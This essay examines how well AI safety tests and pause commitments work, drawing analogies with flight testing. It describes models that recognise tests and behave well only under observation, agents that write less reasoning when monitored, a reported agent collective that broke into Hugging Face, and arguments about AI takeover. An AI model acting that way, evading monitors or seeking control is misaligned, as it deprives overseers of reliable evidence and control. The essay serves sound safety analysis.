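### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10% of new models would be dangerous in real use. In this invented example, a safe model always passes the developer's tests. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise them, and always if it does. Let a be the chance that a dangerous model recognises the tests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

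P = 0.1(0.2 + 0.8a) / [0.1(0.2 + 0.8a) + 0.9]

Suppose also that four successive models all pass, while the chance of recognition rises with ability.

| Model | Chance that a dangerous model recognises the tests | Risk before testing | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Third | 60% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Fourth | 90% | 10% | 9.3% |

The first of the developer's four consecutive passes removed more than three-quarters of the risk and the fourth removed almost none, although the developer might reasonably feel more confident after each one. The fourth model is also the most capable, so it could do the most damage if it turned out to be dangerous.

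More testing doesn't necessarily help much. If the first model passes a second, independent test, its risk falls to 0.4%. But if the third model recognises either every test of this kind or none of them, a second pass reduces its risk only from 7.0% to 6.4%, and further passes can't bring it below 6.25%.

The example pessimistically assumes that a dangerous model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Mythos Preview's behaviour changed only moderately when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. If only a third of the dangerous models that recognised the tests behaved well as a result, the fourth model's risk after a pass would be 4.7%, the same as the second's in the table. But the proportion may change from one model to the next. In peralice's trap, mentioning the benchmark reduced cheating by four percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2.

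The example also assumes that safe models never fail, so any failure shows that a model is unsafe. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that safe models may sometimes fail real tests. If they failed three times in ten through misunderstanding, a failure by the first model would raise the estimated risk from 10% to about 23%. That would justify an investigation, but the team would usually find that the model was safe. After several false alarms, the team might take the next failure less seriously.

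A constant error would be easy to correct for. A team can safely use an airspeed indicator that always reads five knots low once they know about the error. But if the error grows with speed, a correction worked out at 180 knots will be too small at 220, and the team could exceed the limit while the indicator still reads below it.

### Narrowing the gap

A developer can make its tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays real ChatGPT conversations and bases evaluations on failures it has seen. Hsu and Arnesen also report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use by comparing similar decisions in each. This is probably the most useful available remedy, because it lets the developer measure the error instead of assuming there is none.

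However, the situations that worry safety teams most are rare in real use, and teams that have to invent them may struggle to make them look natural. Testers also have to think of these situations in the first place. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, and it calls representative testing of alignment an open research problem.

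Monitoring after release avoids the problem of realism because the setting is real, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But one of its offline monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.

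Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model can therefore respond to observation in deployment as well as in a test.

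Tools that read internal activity could help with both problems because they don't depend on what the model writes. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is especially promising because it lets testers see roughly how the model behaves when it isn't thinking about a test. For now, the tools are more useful for checking other evidence than for making precise measurements. Those that describe activity in words can invent things, and Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, mainly because its researchers have more experience interpreting them.

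Aircraft tests also differ from normal service. Test pilots are specialists who know which manoeuvre comes next, and they fly a new, carefully maintained aircraft in weather the team has chosen. Airline crews may be tired, and their aircraft will be older. A developer can fairly point out that nobody expects aircraft tests to match service perfectly. But flight engineers can list most of these differences and study them one at a time, for example by wearing out a part in a laboratory, and an aircraft can't recognise a test and respond differently.

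As a further continuation criterion, a developer could agree not to widen access if the rate of misbehaviour in the first weeks of use differs from the rate in tests by more than a set limit. This would not work for misbehaviour that occurred only once, when the model had classified the opportunity as real with high confidence.

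## Whether a failed step can be undone

Flight test teams expect some of their predictions to fail. They can accept this partly because the pilot can usually return to a condition the team has already cleared. If the pilot turns back too late, the accident may kill the crew, but it harms few other people, and engineers can learn from it afterwards. Hashii and Thompson, for example, took some of their advice from 26 serious test accidents.

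### What a developer can take back

How much an AI developer can undo depends on the kind of step it has taken.

| Step | What the developer can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model from its own computers | Access, often the same day | Whatever users made or learned with it |
| Giving a model tools and permissions | The permissions | The model's past actions |
| Publishing the weights | Nothing | Every copy |
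| Making a discovery with a model | Nothing, though it can keep the details secret for a time | The knowledge |
| Showing rivals that a method works | Nothing | The rivals' versions |
| Letting people come to depend on a model | Access, at a cost to them | Pressure to restore it |

Hosted access is the easiest to reverse. When Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, nobody had to collect copies from customers, because Anthropic had kept the model on its own computers. Permissions are nearly as easy to withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities.

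Developers also have to be able to undo a failed step quickly enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI now requires during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token, adds roughly 20% to the computation, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In a hypothetical run where 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they would take 180,000 actions before an alert at 30 minutes, and another 180,000 if staff used the further 30 minutes that OpenAI allows them to check for a false alarm.

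OpenAI did not use this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. One purpose of the monitoring is to limit the damage from such wrong predictions.

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not later revoke access to them. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability. This was a sensible precaution, but it can't account for training methods that someone invents later.

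Discoveries can be irreversible even if the model never leaves the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. Deleting both models would not make the algorithms strong again. The remedy is to replace the algorithms, which the two companies plan to do in their own systems by mid-2027.

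Advanced capabilities also spread to rivals. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that this happens quickly because techniques circulate and competitors adapt. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a comparable model. Withdrawing o1-preview at that point would not have made R1 any less available.

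Users' dependence on a model is a weaker obstacle to withdrawing it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested, some of whom had become attached to the older model's manner. A hospital that had rebuilt its work around a model would have a better reason to object, and the developer might hesitate to withdraw the model even when withdrawal was necessary.

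A developer can publish the weights last or not at all, and it can discourage customers from relying on a single model. It has much less control over discoveries and copying, which may begin with the first internal use.

### The argument that the first critical attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI development has one step that nobody could undo. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach after launch.

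1. If AI development continues, someone will build a system (or a group of systems) able to take control of the world from people.
2. Such a system would use that ability unless the developer's methods for aligning or controlling it worked.
3. Developers can test those methods beforehand only on systems too weak to take control.
4. Success on the weak systems doesn't show that the methods will work on the strong one, because the two differ in ways that matter.
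5. If the methods fail on the strong system, people will not get a second attempt.

The methods must therefore work the first time they really matter. The argument doesn't imply that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky has long held that researchers could solve it if they had many decades and could fail as often as engineers usually do.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. One reason to accept it is that a stronger system has options its predecessors lacked, some of which its developers may not have imagined. Another is that a system that aimed to take control but couldn't would have a reason to behave well for the time being, so the developer would expect to see good behaviour whether or not the methods had worked.

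### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the change will be gradual. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier objects that the idea of a single decisive test depends heavily on AI improving very suddenly. If AI improves continuously, as Shah and colleagues assume, the last system too weak to take control would be only slightly weaker than the first one strong enough. Methods that worked on the weaker system should then probably work on the stronger one, which contradicts the fourth premise.

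However, the reply works only to the extent that developers learn from each step, because small steps don't reduce the total risk by themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the dangerous range in one step carries a 20% chance that developers' methods fail. Ten steps with a 2% chance each would still carry a total risk of about 18%. If developers learned enough from each step to cut the risk of the next by a quarter, the total would be about 7%.

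Even when progress is gradual, a system's skill may rise by 1% while its chance of a successful takeover goes from hopeless to good. If the system understands this, its behaviour may change abruptly even though its abilities did not. Gradual progress therefore makes the fourth premise less plausible as a claim about abilities, but barely weakens it as a claim about motives.

Some people add that a slightly stronger system would face many others nearly as strong, which could help contain it. If they are right, the first premise is false for any single system. But systems trained by similar methods may fail in similar ways and may cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

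A better reply is that developers can learn from what happens before the first critical attempt. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed but argued that earlier experiments and failures can teach researchers something about it. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and find out which remedies work. This reply contradicts the strong form of the fourth premise but does not dispute the other four.

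Amodei's experience supports Christiano. Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to a significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

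The same essay also contains evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. OpenAI's containment had failed, and on this account the harm stayed small because the agents weren't capable of doing more.

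Failures probably carry over to stronger systems better than successes do. If a monitor misses a weak model's deception, developers have good reason to expect it to miss a stronger model's, but a monitor that catches the weak model may still miss the stronger one. Developers can therefore learn a great deal from intermediate systems about which methods to abandon, and somewhat less about which to trust. Christiano's reply rebuts the claim that developers go into the critical attempt blind, but it doesn't show that they will be ready. OpenAI's staff, for example, had seen warning signs in May and June and let the evaluation continue.

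The last of these replies is that earlier models can help to align later ones, which is the bootstrapping Shah and colleagues describe. On this view, the methods used on the critical system need not be the ones people developed for weak systems, because by then an AI nearly as capable as that system would be doing the research and much of the supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise expects AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

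This reply is promising but works only under certain conditions. A slightly misaligned helper may produce research that looks right to the people checking it, and nobody can check an alignment method on the critical system without running that system. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows for AI help but still rejects the idea that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China.

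None of these replies is an objection to the fifth premise, and it's hard to see what the objection could be if a system really could take control. Developers could instead make the first premise false by not building such a system until they had better grounds for confidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This raises the question of whether a developer would actually stop.

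### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version made one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

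Anthropic's current policy makes the dependence on competitors explicit. In it, Anthropic distinguishes several situations that might arise once models can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
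| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A strong competitor has weaker safety measures | No specific commitment |

Mowshowitz pointed out the gap in the last row in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and considers that situation the most likely. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases its commitments don't cover, and the policy now says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

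Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. When it announced the change, it also said that its tests had left it too unsure of the risk to persuade anyone else to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

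Anthropic's main argument is valid only if a pause would increase a rival's risk by more than the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a rival's carry 4%. If the careful developer pauses, and the rival gains customers and staff and its risk rises to 4.5%, the total still falls from 5% to 4.5%. If the rival's risk rises to 6%, the pause has made the world more dangerous. Anthropic estimates neither change in its policy, and concedes there that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

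Flight testers don't have to do this sum, because no rival flies the next test point when one manufacturer halts its programme.

Mowshowitz objects that the new policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but it also decides whether that argument is strong. Mowshowitz also worries that the company will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, so nobody will seriously consider pausing when the time comes. This is a good point about recovery in general. A test team plans the recovery before the flight, and a company that has promised customers its next model by a certain date, without planning for a delay, will find it much harder to stop.

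Williams and Freund, analysts at GovAI, were also concerned at first. They thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, while a published report of high risk would not. On reflection they preferred the new policy, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather have a company state its limits openly than maintain a promise it would break. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that the old promise gave outsiders little protection.

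### A delay without a binding rule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had triggered the decision. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve its successors.

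Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model shows that a developer can pause without having promised to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." But Amodei doesn't specify a measurement that would count as satisfactory progress.

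The delay also slows progress less than it might seem to, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's group estimates that postponing this one training run sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would be set back by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 but should, in Häggström's view, stop.

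Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the company to lose its position because of a six-week delay, so fear of competitors is a weak excuse for refusing delays of that length. We can infer little from this about a year-long pause.

### Halting rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI delayed its Astra model under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether models are too dangerous. The framework's highest rating for hacking ability, "critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with this rating needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In early August the company thought Astra might qualify and slowed its development. It later confirmed the rating,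 decided its new safeguards were good enough, and began releasing the model in early September, according to Fortune (2026).

That is fairly close to what a test team would do, since a result triggered a rule and work slowed until something had changed. The main weakness is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the same weeks, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the models the company was building. The 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

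*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal for common rules, under which developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

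The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written safety argument, which an internal governance body must find adequate, before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The framework also says that the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies therefore have rules under which they might stop, but have reserved some freedom to depart from those rules because of competitors.

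### What state law requires

State laws make parts of these policies compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

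New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

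These are duties to publish, report and undergo audits, not to stop at a particular level of danger. California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks has some force, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so a state can't necessarily enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

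Amodei now wants federal law to go further and let the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power but expects bitter disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a given model is safe. An AI regulator with this power would still have to work out its safety standard, whereas aviation regulators can ground an aircraft under standards that manufacturers knew when they designed it.
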